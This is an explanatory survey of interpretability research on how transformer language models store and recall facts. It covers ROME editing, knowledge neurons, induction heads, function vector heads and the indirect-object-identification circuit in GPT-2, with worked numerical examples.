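W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C describes which activation patterns are common in ordinary text, using a sample of Wikipedia. The formula uses C to find the change that least disturbs other stored associations. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is the product of one column and one row.

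In a two-dimensional example, let W and C both be the identity matrix, k = (2, 0) and v = (0, 2). Then Λ = (−0.5, 0.5), and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), as intended, and leaves the key (0, 1) unchanged. But it also turns (1, 1) into (0, 2), so the output for a subject whose key overlaps with the edited one can change too.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. The table gives the share of cases in which GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, both in the edited prompt and in paraphrases. The last column gives the share in which it still assigned a higher probability to the correct answer for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

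| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text in which Curie had invented the first vaccine, while its text about another physicist, Robert Millikan, still had him working in astronomy. However, the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmarks, and Meng and colleagues concluded that the model stores the two associations separately.

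They also tried edits at different layers and tokens. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effects. They took this as evidence that the model stores facts there.

### Does the location predict where to edit?

An agreement between averages may not hold for individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing to 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, recalled correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better in the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect.

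Larger tracing effects did not go with more successful edits. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of a relationship when they measured success on paraphrases, used a second data set, or tested GPT-2 XL.

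Hase and colleagues also tested whether tracing is more relevant to erasing or strengthening a fact than to replacing it. Across four editing methods, tracing accounted for at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely imitates causal tracing and has little practical use.

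Their explanation is that information about a subject builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what the others add. For example, if layers 15 to 20 supply "Paris", a strong enough signal for "Rome" from layer 6 could outweigh them. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Hase and colleagues still credited causal tracing with helping to reveal the role of MLP layers at the last subject token, where ROME also works better than at other tokens. In their view, tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, but not where best to change it.

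Some users of ROME now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applied ROME at the layer set by default in a software library.

### Facts or patterns of words?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether these methods find facts. They applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar, using sentences in which "this" or "these" must agree with a noun. In BERT, one neuron was associated with "this" and "that", and another with "these" and "those". These neurons were in the same layers as the neurons found for facts and were about as localised.

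Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but more often appears with a plural one. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. Suppressing the neurons changed BERT's choice of word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and data set.

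Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the capital of Canada but completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". In another example, the edited model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. On larger sets of such tests, ROME did much worse than it did on the edited statements. They concluded that MLP layers store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

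How damaging this is depends on what counts as knowledge. If knowing a fact means being able to use it in any equivalent form, ROME does not edit knowledge. But Meng and colleagues had already reported that its edits work in only one direction, and an unedited model may also store "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada". In that case the failure would reflect how the model stores facts, and the edit could still have changed one of the places where the model stores this one. The "tooth pain" failure is harder to explain this way, because the wording changes but the direction does not.

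Niu and colleagues agreed with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing had been overinterpreted, but disagreed that understanding mechanisms better may be of little use for changing a model's behaviour. They argued that researchers had understood too little of the mechanism, since both editing methods change only MLP layers and ignore the attention heads that also take part in recall.

### Looking up an athlete's sport

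Knowing which layers recall a fact does not explain how their neurons do it. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this by studying how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They removed everything the lookup did not need, which left five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. This reduced version gave the right sport 86% of the time on a filtered set of names.

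The model can't simply add up evidence from the first name and the surname. Suppose it classified everyone whose total score exceeded a threshold as a basketball player. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both passed, then at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" would have to pass as well, because the two pairs of names have the same combined score. The neurons therefore need to respond to particular combinations. In principle, one neuron can do this:

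n = ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

Each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not, so the neuron is active only when both are.

Two results counted against the simplest hypothesis, which was that many neurons each recognise combinations like this and directly add all the model's stored facts about the person. If that were true, the five layers could work independently, but blocking the connections between them clearly reduced performance. The same neurons should also matter for every fact about Michael Jordan, but in tests of nine such facts, a neuron's importance for one was a poor predictor of its importance for another.

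The researchers also considered a two-stage process, in which early layers turn each full name into a distinctive code and later layers look up the code. If the early layers only produced codes, a probe should not find the sport in those layers. Instead, the probe's accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A mixture of the two stages remained possible, but they could not find a good way to test it.

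One neuron did seem to have a clear role in recognizing baseball players. It was more active on a random baseball player than on a random athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on ordinary text it also responded to the word "External" in "External links", so it was probably polysemantic.

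The series suggests why the search may have failed. Knowing one player's team barely helps a model guess another's, so it has to memorise each case. In a task that allows generalisation, such as recognising objects in images, intermediate steps can represent useful concepts like edges, but pure memorisation has no such concepts to represent. A neuron might have an activation of 3 for one athlete and 1 for another only because those values make the total over all neurons come out right. Google DeepMind's team acknowledged that sports are not a case of pure memorisation, since some surnames provide a clue.

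This argument suggests what to expect but does not prove that no readable explanation exists. Nanda and colleagues tested only two main hypotheses, on one task in one model. They advised treating the early layers as a lookup table that turns a name into a vector of facts, and studying how later layers use that vector.

### The search since 2024

In later work, *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions to the correct answer add up. If recall usually works like this, a search for the one place that stores a fact will find only part of the process.

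Researchers still use knowledge neurons, often as a measuring tool. Wang, Chen and colleagues used them in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* to track whether models recall the facts they need while reasoning. The models sometimes took shortcuts instead, and strengthening recall improved their reasoning. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for knowledge neurons to models that process images as well as text.

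Researchers also still describe neurons as key-value memories. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that these neurons are almost as easy to interpret as the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, a newer method.

In late 2025, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* that the mechanisms by which models store facts were "still unclear". They built MLPs that store facts, whereas most earlier researchers had taken trained models apart. A constructed MLP can show how weights could hold facts, but a trained model may store them differently. In 2026, researchers working on describing every neuron in a model found that facts can be distributed over many neurons and still be readable.

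## Induction heads: reverse-engineering small attention-only transformers

Attention heads also help recall facts, but an attention pattern does not show how a head finds the tokens it draws on. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues tried to work this out from the weights. They had made little progress in understanding MLP layers, so they trained small attention-only transformers with at most two layers and typically 12 heads per layer.

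Without MLP layers, heads in different layers interact only through the residual stream. The stream in these models typically has 768 dimensions, and each head reads from and writes to 64-dimensional parts of it, so two heads can use separate parts without interfering. To measure how much of one head's output a later head picks up, Elhage and colleagues multiply the earlier head's output matrix by the later head's input matrix. They call the product "virtual weights" because it links the two heads directly, however many layers lie between them.

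### Where a head attends and what it writes

A head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. They affect the model only in pairs:

score(t, s) = x(t)ᵀ W_QK x(s), where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

vector copied from s = W_OV x(s), where W_OV = W_O W_V

As before, x(t) and x(s) are the stream at the current token and at a token the head might attend to, and softmax turns the scores into the attention weights A(t, s). The matrix W_QK, the query-key circuit, therefore determines where the head attends. The output-value circuit, W_OV (written as W in the first section), determines what the head writes. We can study the two separately because a head copies the same vector from "keys" whichever later word attends to it, and only the vector's weight changes.

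In the first layer, the stream contains nothing but token embeddings. (These models add information about position only when they compute queries and keys.) Both circuits then become tables with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. If E is the embedding matrix and U the unembedding, the tables are

Eᵀ W_QK E and U W_OV E

The query-key table gives the score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The output-value table shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

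### One layer: a sum of paths

A transformer with no layers at all computes its logits as U e(t), where e(t) is the embedding of the current token. It can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Adding one attention layer adds the heads' outputs to the stream, and multiplying everything by U gives

logits(t) = U e(t) + Σ A_h(t, s) · U W_OV(h) e(s), summed over all heads h and positions s

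Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a stack of layers into a sum in which each term follows one route from the input tokens to the logits. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 13 terms, one for the direct route and one for each head. The expansion is exact apart from normalisation.

Each route through a head involves three tokens: the source that the head attends to, the current token, and the next token whose logit changes. The researchers call this pattern a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens may lie between the source and the current one. In one example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" make "nes" more likely, as in "Knesset".

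Most heads in the one-layer models mainly copied tokens. When they attended to a token, they raised the logit of that token or a similar one. By a summary measure based on the eigenvalues of the output-value table, 10 of 12 heads were copying heads, though Elhage and colleagues caution that the measure is imperfect. Some copying compensated for how the tokenizer splits words. "Ralph" is a single token when a space precedes it but otherwise splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" to an earlier whole "Ralph" and promoted "alph".

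The tables also explained some of the model's mistakes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" with a weight of 0.5 when the current token is either "in" or "at", and its output-value table raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" by 4 each for "keep". The head then raises both words by 2 after either token. This helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" just as much. A single head cannot avoid the error, because its query-key circuit does not involve the next token and its output-value circuit does not involve the current one.

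Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to that of someone who can query a large database. They understand every step of the algorithm, but nobody can keep billions of table entries in mind.

### Two layers: heads that build on other heads

With a second layer, a head can use what earlier heads wrote to the stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and it can happen at each of a head's three inputs:

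- In query composition, an earlier head's output at the current token changes what the later head matches against.
- In key composition, an earlier head's output at a source token changes which queries that token matches.
- In value composition, an earlier head's output at a source token changes what the later head copies from it.

Query and key composition change the later head's attention pattern. Value composition chains two copying steps, which behave like an additional head with attention pattern A(2) × A(1) and output-value circuit W_OV(2) W_OV(1). If both heads attend to the previous token, the chain copies information from two tokens back. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 of these "virtual heads", in addition to its 24 ordinary heads and the direct route.

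When the researchers fixed all attention patterns at their normal values and removed the virtual heads' contribution, the model's error changed only slightly. The most important form of composition was key composition between one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token and several second-layer heads.

Olah later corrected the original diagram, which had omitted some of the model's composition because of a software bug. In particular, two of the second-layer heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head remained as important as before.

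### Building an induction head

The second-layer heads that used this link were induction heads. If the text contains a token A followed by B, and A then appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. In its simplest form, the mechanism has two steps:

1. At B's position, a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes A's identity into the stream. The stream there now records both the token B and the fact that A came before it.
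2. When A appears again, the induction head forms a query from it. The query matches the record of A at B's position, so the head attends to B and copies it.

If the previous-token head works perfectly, the induction head's score for a source position s is

score(t, s) = e(t)ᵀ W_QK W_OV(prev) e(s − 1)

The key at position s comes from the preceding token rather than the token at s. If the product of the two middle matrices gives a high value for identical tokens and a low value for different ones, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token.

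Suppose the text is ten tokens long, beginning with A and B and ending with A. Let the score be 4 at B's position and 0 at the other nine. The attention weight on B is then

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9 × e⁰) = 54.6 / 63.6 ≈ 0.86

If the output-value circuit adds 5 to the logit of a fully attended token, B's logit rises by about 4.3. Each of the other positions has an attention weight of about 0.016, so it adds less than 0.1 to its token's logit. When the current token has not appeared before, the induction heads in these models attend to the first token and have almost no effect on the output.

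This rule does not depend on what A and B are, so it should also work on meaningless text. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which looks nothing like the training data. The induction heads still attended to the right positions. Their weights were also consistent with the rule. By the eigenvalue measure, every induction head had a query-key circuit that matches identical tokens and an output-value circuit that copies.

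Two layers are necessary for this mechanism because a token's embedding contains no information about its neighbour. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) compared one-layer and two-layer models on artificial text in which certain characters each had a partner that always followed them, chosen anew for each sequence. After a pair had appeared once, the two-layer model predicted the partner correctly more than 99% of the time, compared with about 55% for the one-layer model.

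Induction heads also show how an attention pattern can mislead. A heat map of the first-layer head shows only that it attends to the previous token, as several of BERT's heads do. The head's purpose becomes clear only when we see how the later head uses its output.

### A bump in the training loss

In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of the same text, without changing its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most of it, even in large models. They examined 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, at many points during training.

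They could not trace the weights of large models, so they identified induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head has to attend to the token that came next last time and raise that token's logit. They measured in-context learning as

loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. (The paper subtracts in the other order, which only changes the sign.)

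In every model with more than one layer, this measure jumped early in training. In the large models, it rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token's probability is typically e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall training loss had a small bump. One-layer models had neither the bump nor induction heads.

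The predictions changed in the expected way. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the phrase had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments and rated how strongly each supported the claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning.

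| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when in-context learning jumps | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| A change of architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | Plausibility |
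| The known mechanism should improve predictions | Weak, mechanistic | – |
| Small and large models develop in similar ways | – | Analogy |

For the change of architecture, the researchers let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new key(s) = m × key(s) + (1 − m) × key(s − 1)

The model learns the mixing factor m, between 0 and 1, for each head. A single layer can now form an induction head because the key already contains information about the previous token. One-layer models with this change showed the jump that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The experiment covered only these two depths.

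The strongest evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning came from removing heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing them also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but the researchers considered the evidence that they accounted for most of it only suggestive, because a removed head may have been passing information to an MLP layer that also contributed. They had no such ablations for the large models.

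For the large models, the evidence consisted of examples instead. When a text repeated a sentence in another language, one induction head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the corresponding words, even where the word order differed. Another worked on lines such as "blue pear: 3" and "July bird: 0", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a colour or a month and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct category. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens. The mechanism might therefore extend from identical tokens to similar ones, but a few examples cannot establish how much of in-context learning it explains.

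Olsson and colleagues described their case for large models as circumstantial. The jump might be the point when a model first learns to combine layers, in which case other mechanisms could form at the same time as induction heads. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, so events that seem simultaneous may not have been.

Another oddity is that a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had about the same score after the jump, which suggests a problem with the measure. The measure compares the 50th and 500th tokens, so it leaves out the first ten, where large models gain most of their advantage.

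### Tasks that copying cannot solve

In-context learning more often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task and the model performs the task on a new case. For the prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the answer is "Lima". That word appears nowhere in the prompt, so an induction head cannot produce it by copying tokens.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes another kind of head that could help here, whose output represents the task itself, such as naming a country's capital. If researchers average these heads' outputs over many prompts for one task and add the result to the residual stream in a new prompt, the model tends to perform the task even when that prompt contains no useful examples. The added vector is called a function vector, and the heads that supply it are called function vector heads.

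Function vector heads and induction heads are hard to tell apart by their attention. In GPT-J, the function vector heads with the largest effects attended to the answers in the examples, much as an induction head would, but some of them did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, which is the share of its attention that goes to the correct token in repeated random sequences. They also gave it a function vector score. For this, they mixed up the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task, and then replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts:

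score = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer, without the replacement)

For example, if the replacement raises the probability of "Lima" from 5% to 12%, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over many prompts and tasks and took the top 2% of heads by each score.

In seven of the models, no head was in both the induction and function vector groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. Still, in most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads. Removing induction heads could therefore damage few-shot learning simply because some of them also carry information about the task.

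To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and vice versa. They used mean ablation and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Gain from the 50th to the 500th token |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing function vector heads | Falls about as much as with random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Falls more, in models above 345 million parameters |
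| Function vector heads, sparing induction heads | Falls substantially | Falls less, in models above 345 million parameters |

This largely reconciles the two studies. Olsson and colleagues had measured the gain from a longer text, and induction heads matter more for that than function vector heads do, although the difference shrinks in larger models. Function vector heads matter more for few-shot learning, and the difference grows with model size. In the smallest model the two kinds of head had similar effects, so the earlier focus on small models may have added to the impression that induction heads were the main mechanism.

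The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on answers in few-shot prompts but selected induction heads by an attention pattern on random tokens. They used different tasks for selection and testing, but of the same general kind. The result is strong evidence against the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning in larger models, and weaker evidence that function vector heads are the whole explanation.

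Induction heads may still matter during training. In seven Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function vector heads became noticeable only around step 16,000. Many had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more effective function vector mechanism. To test this, researchers would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

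### Several circuits for learning from context

Researchers can follow such changes closely in small artificial tasks. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention model, followed by a small classifier, on three tasks that assigned different labels to the same items. Each prompt contained four labelled items from one task, followed by another item for the model to label. The model could not copy the answer, so it had to infer the task from the examples.

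Its accuracy rose in three steps, each with a different circuit:

- At 30–40%, the model ignored the examples and guessed from the item alone, as one would expect with three possible tasks.
- At about 75%, it also used the labels in the examples, but not which item each label belonged to.
- At 100%, the first layer joined each label to its item, and the second layer used these pairs to identify the task.

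The last circuit reuses part of the induction mechanism. Its first layer attends from each label to the item before it, as a previous-token head would. The middle stage may explain the earlier finding that examples with random labels can still improve a language model's answers. When Minegishi and colleagues gave the model several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but the circuits still changed abruptly. A large model's circuits may therefore change suddenly even when its accuracy rises smoothly.

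The training data can also determine whether an induction head forms at all. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with MLP layers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence followed one of K sets of rules, which gave the probability that one symbol would follow another. A model can predict such a sequence by using an induction head to look up what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence, which works for any rules. Alternatively, it can memorise all K sets of rules and work out which one applies.

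With fewer than about 94 sets of rules, the model went straight to memorising them. With more, it abruptly formed an induction head. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 sets, the induction head was temporary, and the model eventually memorised the rules.

In the memorising circuit, the second attention layer averages information from the whole sequence into one vector that identifies the rules. When Gibson and colleagues used activation patching to insert the vector from a sequence with different rules, the model's predictions followed those rules. The vector works much like a function vector. In both circuits, the first layer attends to the previous symbol, which suggests how a model could change from one circuit to the other without starting again. However, sequences of ten symbols are much simpler than language.

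The boundary at 94 depends partly on which circuit forms first. It roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of previous-symbol attention, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by telling the model which rules applied. The architecture therefore does not guarantee that an induction head will form.

### Why induction heads appear suddenly

An induction head needs two attention layers to work together, and neither seems useful without the other. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied how training overcomes this obstacle. Their model received N items, each followed by its label, and had to give the label of a repeated item. In a simplified version of the model, three numbers were enough to describe the induction head: how strongly each label attends to its item, how strongly the repeated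 item attends to the matching label, and how strongly the retrieved label influences the output.

Muşat and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, the three always develop in reverse order. The output comes first, because even an average of everything in the text contains the right label. The second layer's matching comes next. Before the first layer has learned anything, it averages over all tokens so far. The second item is therefore absent from the average at the first label, makes up a quarter of the average at its own label, which is the fourth token, and makes up a sixth at the third label. This small difference is enough for the second layer to start matching. Training then strongly pushes the first layer to attend to the right item, and the head is soon complete.

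Bietti and colleagues had found a similar order in their artificial text. Their model first learned which characters usually follow which, and then formed the parts of the induction head, starting with those nearest the output. Gibson and colleagues also found that the second layer's matching develops faster than the first layer's attention to the previous symbol.

Softmax helps explain why the last stage is so abrupt, because it can turn slow, steady growth in a score into a sudden change in behaviour. If one token out of 256 has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, that token receives only 1% of the attention. At a score of 4 it receives 18%, and at 7 it receives 81%.

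Induction heads take longer to form on longer texts, by an amount that depends on the task. In the model of Muşat and colleagues, the time grows with the square of the number of items, so doubling the number of items takes four times as long. For a simplified model that predicts only the last symbol of a sequence of length N, Gibson and colleagues derived a time proportional to N / log N, so going from 256 to 512 symbols takes about 1.8 times as long. Their formula does not cover training algorithms more sophisticated than plain gradient descent, so neither result predicts when induction heads will form in a large language model.

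### What the theory leaves out

Elhage and colleagues regarded the absence of MLP layers as the main weakness of their work. Path expansion relies on each step being linear once the attention patterns are fixed. Neurons apply a nonlinear function, so researchers can trace paths to a neuron's input and from its output, but they also have to work out what the neuron responds to.

Induction heads also occur in large models, and in GPT-2 small they are part of a larger circuit that completes sentences with the right name. But Elhage and colleagues expected their methods to explain less than a third of a standard transformer's parameters, because MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters and many attention heads work together with those layers. Further progress seemed to require neurons that people could interpret individually, and the team had found few. The main exceptions were neurons about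 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings. The team suspected that superposition made the other neurons hard to interpret.

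## Indirect object identification: a circuit of attention heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior through the model's attention heads. They called the task indirect object identification, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. GPT-2 small is a full language model with MLP layers, unlike the attention-only models in which Elhage and colleagues had found induction heads.

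The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argued that 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads carry out roughly this procedure.

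### From the repeated name to the answer

The table follows the order of computation in the example sentence. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Kind of head | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came before |
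| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Signals that the name is a repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Final "to" | Varies | Replaces ablated name movers |

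The circuit detects that "John" occurs twice in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. Induction heads, which rely on the previous-token heads, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". An induction head would usually then promote "went" as the next word, but here later heads use its output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how they do this.

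The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to the final "to", where the model makes its prediction. Their output changes the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

Name movers copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested this by using the heads' output-value matrices to simulate full attention to a single name. That name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Negative name movers suppress the name they attend to. The researchers guessed that this protects the model from confident mistakes.

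### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the logits. Ordinary activation patching mixes a head's direct effect on the logits with its effect through later heads, so they introduced path patching. This method measures a head's direct effect on a chosen receiver, which can be the logits or another head's queries, keys or values.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". Save the activations from both runs.
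2. Run the original again, but give the sender its output from the altered sentence and hold every other head at its original output. Record the input that now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and let all later layers respond normally.

The resulting drop in the logit difference measures how important the link is. Step 2 recomputes the MLP layers, so routes through them still count as part of the link.

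Path patching to the logits revealed the name movers. Path patching to the name movers' queries then revealed the four S-inhibition heads. When the researchers patched the paths from all four heads at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

### Three tests of a circuit

A list of important heads may still leave out something the model needs, so Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone. They ablated all other heads, along with the circuit's own heads at positions where it does not use them, by replacing each output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. These averages preserve the grammar and the fact that a name should come next, but contain no information about which name occurs twice. They left the MLP layers in place.

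If F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) that of the circuit, the three tests are

faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit

minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K such that |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)| is large

On the first test the gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

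The completeness test checks whether a circuit leaves out heads that duplicate the work of others. Suppose either of two groups of heads can solve the task alone. A circuit that contains only one group is faithful, but if we remove that group from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still succeeds. Wang and colleagues could not test every possible set K of heads to remove. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps between the circuit's score and the model's, but when they searched for the worst cases, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's score. These sets mixed several kinds of head, and the researchers could not explain them.

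Every head passed the minimality test, some narrowly. Removing head 7.9 lowered the circuit's score from 0.92 to 0.24 when the other three S-inhibition heads had already been removed. Removing backup head 9.0 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41 when all the name movers and negative heads had already been removed.

The researchers also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads. Its score differed from the model's by 0.1, so it would have looked like the better explanation on faithfulness alone. But it did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads.

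### Heads that compensate for one another

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added the eight with the largest effect to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved like weak name movers. The other four were more varied; one, for example, attended mainly to the wrong name.

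Ablation can therefore greatly underestimate a head's normal contribution. In an invented example, the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, the backup heads add 0.5 and the negative heads subtract 1, for a total of 2.5. After we ablate the name movers, the backup heads add 2.3 and the negative heads subtract 0 because there is nothing to suppress. The total falls by only 0.2, although the name movers had contributed 3.

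Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected it came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) showed that self-repair also occurs on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete but sometimes exceeded the original effect, and this large variation between prompts makes it hard to correct for. Part of the repair came from rescaling in the final layer normalisation, and part from small sets of neurons.

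### What the 87% depends on

The faithfulness score depends on the method of ablation as well as on the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with several reasonable variations. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated individual connections at those positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they ablated at every position, or when they used activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages.

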